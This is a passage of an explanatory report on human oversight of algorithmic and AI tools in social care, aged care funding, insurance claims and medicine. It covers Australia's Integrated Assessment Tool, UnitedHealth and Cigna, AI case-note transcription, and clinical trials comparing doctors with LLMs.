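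The same interview shows why self-reports are weak evidence. The practitioner had said earlier that even five flags would not guide her decision. Others may also have underestimated their own deference. Two of the four sites had not yet started using their tool in everyday work, so people there were predicting their behaviour. The tools' designers had also helped to arrange the interviews.

Practitioners can ignore a tool without judging it well. Those who ignored theirs tended to understand it poorly, and one had "no clue" how it produced a risk score. Seven of the nine who combined the tool with their judgment showed biases of their own. Several said they would treat a low-scoring child with more caution because a similar case had gone wrong the week before. Scepticism that comes from poor understanding or a recent bad experience may lead workers to reject right and wrong scores alike.

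Some practitioners expected deference to grow as the tools became routine. One feared that staff would come to accept the tool's output without question and "stop speaking to people". Snow thinks deference may have been rare partly because employers had told staff not to base decisions solely on the tool.

### Would a care home see the same resistance?

The child protection findings may not apply to the pain app, partly because the tools do different kinds of task, whatever the sector. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research has mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle discover the right answer, such as a disease or an aircraft fault. Research has more often found people rejecting algorithms that forecast human behaviour, such as whether a student will do well or a defendant will turn up in court.

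A score for a child's risk of entering foster care is a forecast, while a pain score is closer to a diagnosis, because the man either is in pain or isn't. If people defer more to AI diagnoses than to AI forecasts, the app would attract more deference than the child protection tool, whoever was using it. Hospital staff might defer to it as much as care workers do. But this pattern comes from comparing separate bodies of research, and no single experiment has established it here.

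The working conditions differ as well. The staff in Allegheny County could check a score against the family's records, and had done the job without one. The Colorado teams had colleagues in the room. The care worker has only the man's face, her memory of him and perhaps a care plan to go on. Giving her the right to call a nurse whenever she is worried, whatever the score, would partly make up for this, and she would not have to prove the app wrong before getting help.

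When a tool sets a person's care hours or budget, staff may have no power to override the result, even if they can see it is wrong.

### Case notes written by AI

Social workers have much more reason to rely on AI that writes their records than on AI that scores risk, because many of them dislike writing records. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using the same transcription tool by 2025. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society. In February 2026 the institute published a study of these tools based on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities. Most of the interviews were with social workers in England and Scotland who had used the tools, and the rest were with council managers and technical experts.

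The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Some said the tools halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved only a few minutes. The savings can be large because social workers have so much paperwork. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway said that staff there had been working nine hours of unpaid overtime a week. In a pilot, a transcription tool saved them up to nine hours of administration a week.

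Everyone expected the social worker to check the text, but nobody had defined what checking involved. Some social workers told the institute that they spent two minutes skimming a note for glaring errors before pasting it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line, and a few took so long that the tool saved them no time. Parker reports that some spent hours checking.

One social worker found that a note recorded signs of suicidal thoughts in a person who had never mentioned any, and removed the passage. Other errors were missed. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes an interviewee who had seen wrong names, and a conversation about somebody's cat, on a child's file that a colleague had not proofread properly.

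None of the interviewees reported errors of this kind surviving in their own records, though several had seen them in colleagues' work. Some interviewees were probably missing errors too, though they may instead have been unusually careful. People don't know about the errors they have missed, so asking social workers about their own notes will tend to understate the problem.

The study cannot show how often errors get through, or whether handwritten notes contain fewer. Parker acknowledges that AI notes, used responsibly, may be as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's. Councils seldom have the data to settle this, because their evaluations tend to measure time saved. One manager wanted to test whether staff using the tools could make two home visits a day instead of one. Parker argues that councils should protect time for careful checking, which the extra visits would use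 up.

The social workers accepted responsibility for the text, which fits their professional ethics, but they can't control how the model behaves. The institute's researchers warn that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors that originate in the software. Agencies in the same meeting may also follow different rules. Some police forces have banned the tools from meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy. Speaking for the institute in the webinar, Oliver Bruff said that health services must treat transcription tools as medical devices, while social workers have no equivalent rules. The MHRA has since narrowed that difference by leaving such tools outside the device rules if a clinician reviews their output.

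People who use social care seem to care a good deal about whether someone checks an AI tool's work. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) asked carers in England to read about an assessment of someone's care needs. The social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. When no check was mentioned, the carers rated the process much worse on nearly every question about fairness. When the summary was checked, they rated the process better than handwritten notes on some questions, such as transparency, and worse on others, such as privacy. The carers were told only that the social worker had checked the summary, so their ratings could not reflect how thorough the check was.

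### Why a false record is harder to catch than a bad score

A social worker who doubts a risk score can check it against the file. An AI-drafted note is itself part of the file, so the social worker, like a doctor checking a scribe's note, has mainly memory to check it against. That memory fades within days, is probably weakest after a run of visits, and may change when the social worker reads the draft. The recording would help if the council kept it, but listening again to an hour-long visit takes an hour.

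Omissions from a summary are harder to spot than errors such as a wrong name, because the reader has to remember, for example, a child's remark to see that it was left out. Bias is even harder to notice. Parker gives the example of slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which a social worker might find harder to spot than a plain mistake. If a tool consistently described women's needs as slightly less serious than men's, each note could look reasonable on its own.

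Bruff's interviewees also objected to the wording of some drafts. One described the way her tool referred to children as "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. A colleague in a hurry might leave the wording unchanged because every fact was correct.

A case note also looks like a record of what happened, unlike a score, which looks like an estimate. Anyone who reads the note a year later was probably not at the visit and has no reason to question it. In the Colorado trial, teams saw the score only at the meeting where they decided whether to investigate, but a case note can influence later assessments and court proceedings. People who grew up in care may also ask to read their files as adults to understand what happened to them, and a false sentence can mislead them about their own history.

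AI tools that write case notes can also affect the tools that score risk. Both of the AI tools in Snow's study drew on case notes. If an AI-written note wrongly mentions violence at home, a risk tool may raise the family's score, and a worker who checks the score against the file will find the same false sentence. Staff in Allegheny County caught some of the miscalculated scores because the original records were still correct. As AI writes more of the records, staff will lose some of that independent evidence.

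### Comparing health and social care staff directly

None of these studies gave health and social care staff the same tool and compared what they did. According to Eiermann and colleagues, there is little research on how officials respond to risk scores, and most of it is about the police and the courts.

Comparing how often staff reject AI advice in different studies is misleading, because the tools give them different information. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians rejected 23% of red alerts outright, while staff in Allegheny County decided against 34% of mandatory investigations. The higher rate in Allegheny County does not show that social workers resist AI more. A red alert usually pointed to a specific problem in the clinician's own plan, and reviewers judged more than nine in ten alerts sound. The Allegheny score predicted a family's future without using the allegation that staff had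 to judge, so staff had more reason to set the score aside.

Researchers could compare the two settings fairly using an app that warns when an older person's health is deteriorating, since hospital wards and care homes could both use it. They would give staff in both settings the same simulated patients, plant the same wrong scores, and record each person's own judgment before showing the app's score. Some care workers, chosen at random, would be able to phone a nurse. If care workers accepted more wrong scores than ward staff, but the difference disappeared for those who could phone a nurse, the problem would be their isolation, which employers can fix without waiting for better software.

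## What happens when an algorithm sets how much care is funded?

Most of the professionals described so far could reject the AI's output, even if they seldom did. When software sets how much care a government or an insurer pays for, the professional may lack that power or have reason to fear using it. In Australia, assessors cannot change the level of home-care funding that an algorithm calculates, even when they think it is wrong. Staff at UnitedHealth, an American insurer, could depart from software's predictions of how long patients would need nursing care, but a lawsuit alleges that managers pressed them not to. Doctors at Cigna, another American insurer, reportedly rejected claims in batches without opening the files. Official inquiries have examined the Australian case. The American accounts come mainly from journalists and plaintiffs, and both companies dispute them.

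### From interview to funding level

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with washing so that older people can stay in their own homes. GEN Aged Care Data's *Support at Home Program Data Report Q3 2025-26* lists eight funding levels, plus four for people who moved over from the previous scheme. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an article from The Conversation reprinted by Hindustan Times. Someone placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year in funding.

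An assessor records the person's situation on a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The table shows how a case moves through the system, as described in press accounts and in *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law.

| Step | Who or what does it | Can the assessor change the result? |
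|---|---|---|
| Interview | An assessor, who can use up to 11 established clinical tests | Yes, by deciding what to ask and record |
| Funding level | A classification algorithm | No |
| Place in the queue | A separate priority algorithm | No |
| Support plan | The assessor and the older person | Yes, within the funding level |
| Formal decision | A delegate, whom the law authorises to approve care | No, and neither can the delegate |
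| Review | The department, if the person asks in writing within 28 days | No |

The classification algorithm works in three layers. It starts with what the person can do, then considers how well their existing help meets their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities. A woman who cannot shower alone might therefore get a different level depending on whether her daughter helps her and whether she has another serious difficulty. The government's published rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations used in the third, which are formulas fitted to past assessments.

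### How assessors lost the override

The department had not settled how much say a person would keep while it was developing the tool. It ran a three-month trial from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a firm hired to review the data, understood that further testing would help decide whether a human kept final responsibility for funding. The firm mainly assessed whether the data suited a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding, and said its review did not cover whether the algorithm was good enough to replace the human decision-maker.

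Assessors also seldom used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, and the department had to remind them to do so. Critics have since complained that the tool underestimates the needs of people with dementia. The missing test data could have contributed to any underestimate, but nobody has shown that it did, and the department later drew on many more assessments.

On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, the department issued a new assessment manual. It allowed assessors to override the algorithm only to recommend certain short-term services or residential care. According to officials' talking points, assessors had to accept the result for ongoing help at home. Officials also prepared for a question that described the change as "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" and asked how anyone could be sure of the algorithm's results.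 The suggested reply was that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors used their judgment in filling in the form. Another suggested reply was that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people but could use culturally appropriate tests during the interview.

The software still had an override button for the permitted exceptions, and it prompted assessors for a reason when they used it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. An assessor who used the button to move someone from level 3 to level 4 would have broken the department's instructions.

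Even an assessor who spends an hour with a man, notices that he is at risk, and correctly judges that the level is too low must accept it. In the London summariser case, an accident kept a correct judgment out of the record, but in Australia the rules prevent the assessor's judgment from taking effect. Britain's data protection regulator would not count the assessor or the delegate as a meaningful reviewer, because neither can influence the level once the algorithm has produced it.

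Officials justified the change by citing section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level and which they said left no room for a different result. But department staff were still discussing the legal position shortly before the launch. In an email of 19 October, an official wrote that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out most of that exchange.

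### The department's case

The department says that the tool is not AI. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that the department told its sister publication it was "not aware" of AI being used in aged care needs assessments and had no plans to use it. The distinction has some merit, because fixed rules and equations give the same result for the same answers, and an expert who has them can recalculate any case, which is impossible with a chatbot. But it does not help an assessor who recalculates a case, finds that the formula has missed something and has no power to act on it.

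Ministers also argue that a person still shapes the result. The Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", because it relies on what assessors record first (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). He is partly right, since an assessor who misses signs of confusion will get the wrong level for that person. But the assessor's judgment reaches the algorithm only as answers to set questions. Suppose a woman manages her medicines only because a neighbour reminds her every evening, and that neighbour is about to move away. The move cannot affect her level unless a question captures it.

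The quality of the answers is also uneven. An assessor cannot see an unsteady walk or an empty fridge over the phone, and an official told a Senate hearing that assessors carried out about 24% of assessments that way, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

Another weakness is that experts built the scores by using people's assessment answers to estimate how much support those people would need. According to the article in Hindustan Times, the best method would be to assess many people, record the services they then received, and check whether those services led to good results. No public evidence shows that anyone did this. An algorithm built from the experts' estimates can reproduce them consistently, but it cannot add information the experts lacked, because they worked from the same answers.

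The department has since added a way to edit an assessment afterwards. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who thinks it creates inefficiencies while avoiding deeper questions about the tool. Editing is a good way to fix a mistaken answer, but if the formula is faulty, the assessor could correct the result only by recording a less accurate answer.

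### Complaints and reviews

By about the spring of 2026, around 800 older people had asked for a review of their assessment, and the Older Persons Advocacy Network reported a 50% rise in requests for information and advocacy over three months. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports a nearly sixfold rise in review requests. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

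A provider told HelloCare (2026) about a client in her eighties who lived alone with no family and held a level 3 package. An assessor and an advocate visited her and both thought the evidence pointed to level 7, but the tool gave her no increase. She had to post a letter to dispute the result formally. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), the Ombudsman described a family who faced a wait of ten to eleven months and whose mother had a progressive neurological disease. That complaint was about the wait, not the funding level.

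None of these figures is an error rate. The department cites more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. At that pace, 800 requests in the programme's first half-year would come from fewer than one in a hundred people assessed. This low rate is weak evidence that the results are right, because people often do not know how the algorithm reached their level, and some are too ill to challenge it. The requests are also weak evidence of widespread error, because providers are paid from these packages and benefit from higher levels, and new programmes tend to attract complaints whatever their quality.

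A review may also be unable to fix the kind of mistake people complain about. A reviewer who must apply the same criteria can correct a wrong answer on the form but cannot change a formula that turns correct answers into the wrong level of care.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about the federal government, had warned agencies about this kind of problem before the programme began. His office's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), published that September, used one man's complaint to argue that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. In April 2026 he announced an investigation of the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

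The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he confirmed that assessors have no legal authority to replace the algorithms' results, even when they judge a result clinically inappropriate. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal rules and "may still not". The most important of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests.

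He also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission. Robodebt was an earlier government scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically, often incorrectly. The commission wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a way to challenge them and publish the underlying rules and algorithms. It also wanted a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials had told the Senate there had been no audit of the aged care algorithm and no consultation on its final form.

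The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. A year earlier, an official in the department had written that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. Both descriptions were fair, because the equations were simple enough for an expert to check. But outside experts could not check them while the department kept them unpublished. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after the algorithm began to set people's funding. The Ombudsman welcomed the release but thought it was unclear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce results.

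The department told the Ombudsman that it had tested the questions in 22,000 live trials and refined the algorithm using the 200,000 later assessments. He replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. His findings are therefore strong evidence that the department ran the system without adequate safeguards, but they do not show how many people it underfunded.

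UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, summarising The Guardian, reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. This complicates his main recommendation, because it is a reason for caution about giving every assessor an override. But unqualified assessors are a problem under the present system too, because the algorithm depends on their answers.

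### Attempts to restore the override

The opposition Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored a bill to let qualified assessors overturn a result they believed understated a person's needs or priority. By early July 2026 it had passed the Senate, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. In the House of Representatives, Labor moved to shut down debate (Aged Care Insite, 2026), and the bill stalled.

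Aged Care Insite reports that the bill would let assessors raise a level that was too low, but mentions no power to reduce one that was too high. On that description, overrides would protect people from the more dangerous mistake, a level that is too low, but could only add to the programme's cost. If each override moved a person up one level, a thousand overrides would cost between A$5.3 million and A$20 million a year.

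*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised a new layer of human intervention. On 16 October the government announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Assessors will be able to refer results they think are wrong, but the department will make the decision. The Ombudsman doubted that this was enough. The route would at least let someone act on an assessor's doubts, though the department also manages the budget and so has a reason to interpret "exceptional" narrowly. The route's value will depend largely on how many referrals the department accepts and how long frail people have to wait for an answer.

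The government has also set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. A separate independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities is due to report in the first half of 2027.

A Senate committee added to the pressure in November. The terms of reference in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) do not mention the algorithm, but it became one of the inquiry's main concerns. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* summarises the committee's interim report, which made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. The committee's Labor senators reserved their view until the final report, and the committee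 extended its inquiry to November 2027. Assessors who disagree with a funding level still cannot change it.

Whether the government removed the override to save money is disputed. Senators say the algorithms underassess people and create artificial scarcity. The department says funding is limited and it has to share it fairly. A member of Parliament pointed out that the government had spent A$1.4 billion less on aged care in the last financial year than it had budgeted. The minister blamed this on providers' lack of capacity. Neither the Ombudsman's findings nor the released documents show that anyone designed the algorithm to hold levels down. More than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June, so a higher level would not have brought all of them more care straight away. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate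 Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool as one of several causes of older people's decline, along with long waits, rising prices and charges to users.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with a large database of earlier ones. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, used it in managing care for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of the government's Medicare insurance.

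In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his nursing care while his doctors still thought he needed it, and his family paid for about a year until he died. The complaint alleges that the company knew the nH Predict algorithm was inaccurate, since patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. It also alleges that the company relied on only about 0.2% of members appealing.

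People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% success rate among appeals probably overstates the rate of error among all denials. The alleged 0.2% appeal rate matters more for oversight. If it is right, appeals would correct almost none of the errors, however often they succeeded, and patients would depend on the staff who first handled their cases.

The most serious allegation concerns those staff. Casey Ross and Bob Herman (2023), in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, an investigation for the health news site STAT, reported that managers had set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the software's prediction, and later within 1%. They drew on internal documents and former employees. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Case managers could formally depart from the prediction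 but would have almost no room to do so without missing the target. The lawsuit alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who strayed.

UnitedHealth denies that the software decides coverage. It says staff use the prediction as a guide to the help a patient may need, and doctors decide whether to refuse coverage under Medicare's criteria. This is compatible with much of what STAT reported, because even if a doctor signs every refusal, an employee whose performance rating depends on the prediction can still influence which cases reach that doctor and the recommendation in the file. To settle the matter, a court would need to see the targets, the discipline records and how often staff departed from the predictions.

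*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its process during this period, but the figures alone cannot show that nH Predict caused the rise.

In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers they could use software to predict a patient's length of stay but could not end care based on the prediction alone. A target like the one STAT described would be hard to detect under that rule, because each file would still contain a human's decision.

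In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the lawsuit's seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two concern the insurer's contract with its members. The insurer said in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the families can argue that it broke that promise by letting software make them. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations are true.

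### Cigna's denials in bulk

Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve any claim they reviewed, but they reportedly rejected claims without reading them. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, described a system called PxDx that compared the test or procedure on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor to be signed off as not medically necessary. Company records the reporters obtained showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

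At that speed, the doctors would have spent about 100 hours on 300,000 refusals. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting fifty at a time took ten seconds. Nobody can read a patient's file in a second, but these numbers do not show how many refusals were wrong. If a test has no accepted use for the diagnosis on the claim, refusing it unread may give the same answer as a careful review. A doctor was needed when the patient's file contained a reason for the test that the diagnosis code left out.

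Cigna said the reporting was biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and said the software did not use AI. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. The harm therefore differs from what UnitedHealth's patients allege, but a patient who receives an unexpected bill may avoid the next test. As with the Australian department, the claim that the software is not AI does not answer the objection that nobody considered the individual case.

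According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal such a refusal. A company that expects so few appeals has little financial reason to pay doctors for longer reviews, since most refusals made without reading the file will stand whether or not they are right. Patients have sued Cigna over the system in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. State laws that require a doctor to consider the file before refusing cover are aimed at this practice.

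### Does less discretion make funding fairer?

The Australian department's best argument is that people with similar needs should get similar funding, whoever assesses them. Human assessors differ in experience, sympathy and mood, like the child protection workers who grew more cautious after a recent case had gone badly. An override may also favour people with persuasive relatives or a professional advocate. When money or staff are short, extra help for one person can mean a longer wait for someone whose assessor followed the rules.

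An imaginary example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that assessors working without an algorithm get the right amount on average, but that any one of them is typically A$6,000 too high or too low. An algorithm gives the right amount to three-quarters of applicants and A$7,000 too little to the remaining quarter, who have dementia. Statisticians separate the two kinds of error in a standard formula:

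average squared error = (systematic error)² + (spread)²

For the assessors, this gives 0 + 6,000², a typical error of A$6,000. The algorithm underfunds the quarter of applicants who have dementia by A$7,000 and makes no error for the rest, which gives a typical error of A$3,500. The algorithm is much more accurate overall, but another interview will not help the applicants with dementia, because the same answers always produce the same funding level. An applicant underfunded by an assessor could hope for a different one next time.

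The consistency also depends on the interview. Two assessors who record the same woman's memory differently can give her different funding levels, and near the border between levels a single answer could change her funding by thousands of dollars a year. This is a problem for the government's defence as a whole, because the more the assessor's judgment shapes the result, as the minister says it does, the less the algorithm can remove differences between assessors.

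Critics reply that rules cannot cover decisions about care. The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care* draws on the American policy researcher Michael Lipsky, who argued in 1980 that teachers, social workers and other frontline staff need discretion because rules are always incomplete and every client is different. Without discretion, assessors can respond only to what the tool allows for. This argument explains why assessors will sometimes need to override the tool, but it does not show that they will do so in the right cases.

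Evidence is needed to decide whether assessors should be able to override the algorithm. In the example, 250 of every 1,000 applicants get too little. If assessors corrected half of those results and needlessly raised one in ten of the others, they would correct 125 and needlessly raise 75, so the override would be worth having. If they corrected only a quarter, they would correct about 62 and still needlessly raise 75. The department has not published a test of this kind. Taylor Fry treated removing the human as outside its review, and the Ombudsman did not measure how often the algorithm was wrong.

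The department could have collected some of the evidence by allowing overrides and recording them. If assessors across the country kept raising the levels the formula assigned to people with dementia, that would suggest either a fault in the formula or a shared habit among assessors. Independent clinicians could examine a sample of cases to find out which. If the department was worried about inconsistency, it could have required a written reason and a second assessor's agreement for each override, and published how often each organisation used them. When overrides are forbidden, officials can't see such patterns and have to rely on complaints, and the Ombudsman found that the department had made too little use of complaints to detect problems.

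## Does human review still help when the AI is more accurate?

Letting people overrule an AI is worthwhile only if they correct more errors than they introduce, and this gets harder as the AI improves. The careful reviewer from the earlier example corrects 45% of wrong recommendations and overturns 5 in every 900 right ones. The table shows this reviewer's results with increasingly accurate tools.

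| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 5.3 | 32.8 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

When only 10 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, review raises the number of errors from 10 to 11. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but has fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to change by mistake. By the earlier formula, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove when the AI makes fewer than about 12 per 1,000. A writer in Medical Economics concludes that doctors who oversee AI might make care worse.

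A doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its results if they can tell which of its answers are wrong. The table counts every error equally. If instead accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as overturning a right one, review still helps until the AI makes only two or three errors per 1,000.

A hospital could also require a second reviewer to agree before an override takes effect. The second reviewer would see only about ten cases in every thousand. With 10 wrong recommendations, two equally skilled reviewers would both object to about two of them, and would almost never both object to a correct one. That leaves about 8 errors instead of 11. This estimate assumes that the two judge independently. Doctors with the same training may make the same needless overrides, which would push the number of errors back towards 11.

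### Doctors with a chatbot that outscored them

Much of the argument against routine review rests on a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%.

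The doctors in this trial asked the chatbot whatever they liked, rather than reviewing the answers it gave the researchers. The researchers had refined their own prompt and supplied each case with its questions, so many of the doctors may never have seen an answer that would have scored 92%. The trial therefore shows that access to a strong chatbot did not help the doctors much, but not that they made good answers worse.

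Later trials found that doctors do better with AI than without it, but not that they clearly do better than the AI alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a second trial by Goh's team, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors using GPT-4 in that trial did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups did better than doctors using ordinary reference sources, but neither clearly outperformed the AI alone.

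Newer models have widened the gap on written cases. A team from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, on the records of real emergency patients. The model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% to 55.3% for doctors, according to Epocrates. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model and two experienced physicians worked from the same limited information at three points in each patient's stay. The model's advantage was greatest at triage, when the least information was available.

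*“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* reports that o1-preview's median score was 89% on five cases about how to manage a patient. GPT-4 alone had scored 42%, doctors using GPT-4 41%, and doctors using ordinary sources 34%. The score a reviewer would have to improve on therefore more than doubled in one generation of models. However, these tests used only text, and a doctor in an emergency department can also look at the patient.

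Doctors' ability to tell good AI advice from bad has not kept pace with the AI's accuracy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from an LLM raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor had been wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if its citation did not support the answer and 77% if it did. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor switched 8% of the time without a supporting citation and 65% with one. Doctors were therefore more likely to accept both good and bad advice when the citation supported it, and the gap between the two rates shrank from 26 points to 12. The citations may not have caused all of this change, because doctors themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer and the study did not assign supporting citations at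 random.

### Teams that did worse than their better half

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere, that compared people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. This is a small loss, roughly the gap between the 50th and 41st percentiles of a group. The loss was larger in decision-making tasks. But people with AI did better than people without it in 85% of the studies, and by a wider margin (0.64 standard deviations).

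Combining human and AI judgment improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better, according to an Epocrates article. The article also reports that people's reluctance to follow algorithms, which appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice, is strongest among experts. The behavior of the Nairobi clinicians who did not act on sound red alerts is consistent with this reluctance, although they were not specialists.

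The right comparison depends on whether a hospital may let the AI decide alone. If a doctor has to make the decision, the alternative to the team is a doctor without AI, and the team usually does better. The loss of 0.23 matters only where the software could act alone. Even then, the hospital has to know beforehand that the AI performs better than the doctor on that hospital's patients, whereas the researchers could work this out from the results.

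### Fewer radiologists for the safest scans

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to a system in which AI chose whether one or two radiologists should read each one. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

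The most important test was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after the screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit, 18% more interval cancers with AI, was within the 20% that the researchers had set as acceptable. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with standard reading, and false alarms were equally rare among healthy women. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

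A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the trial is not evidence that AI can screen alone. It does show that the programme could drop the second reading for scans the AI rated low-risk and still find more cancers overall. The result also reduces a concern from the small eye-tracking experiment, in which readers with AI help overlooked cancers that the AI had missed. If that harm had been common in the Swedish programme, interval cancers should have risen, and they did not. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm), so finding some of the extra cancers may not have helped patients.

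*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for diabetic eye disease with no specialist checking the images. The software found 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

### Reviewing a consultation afterwards

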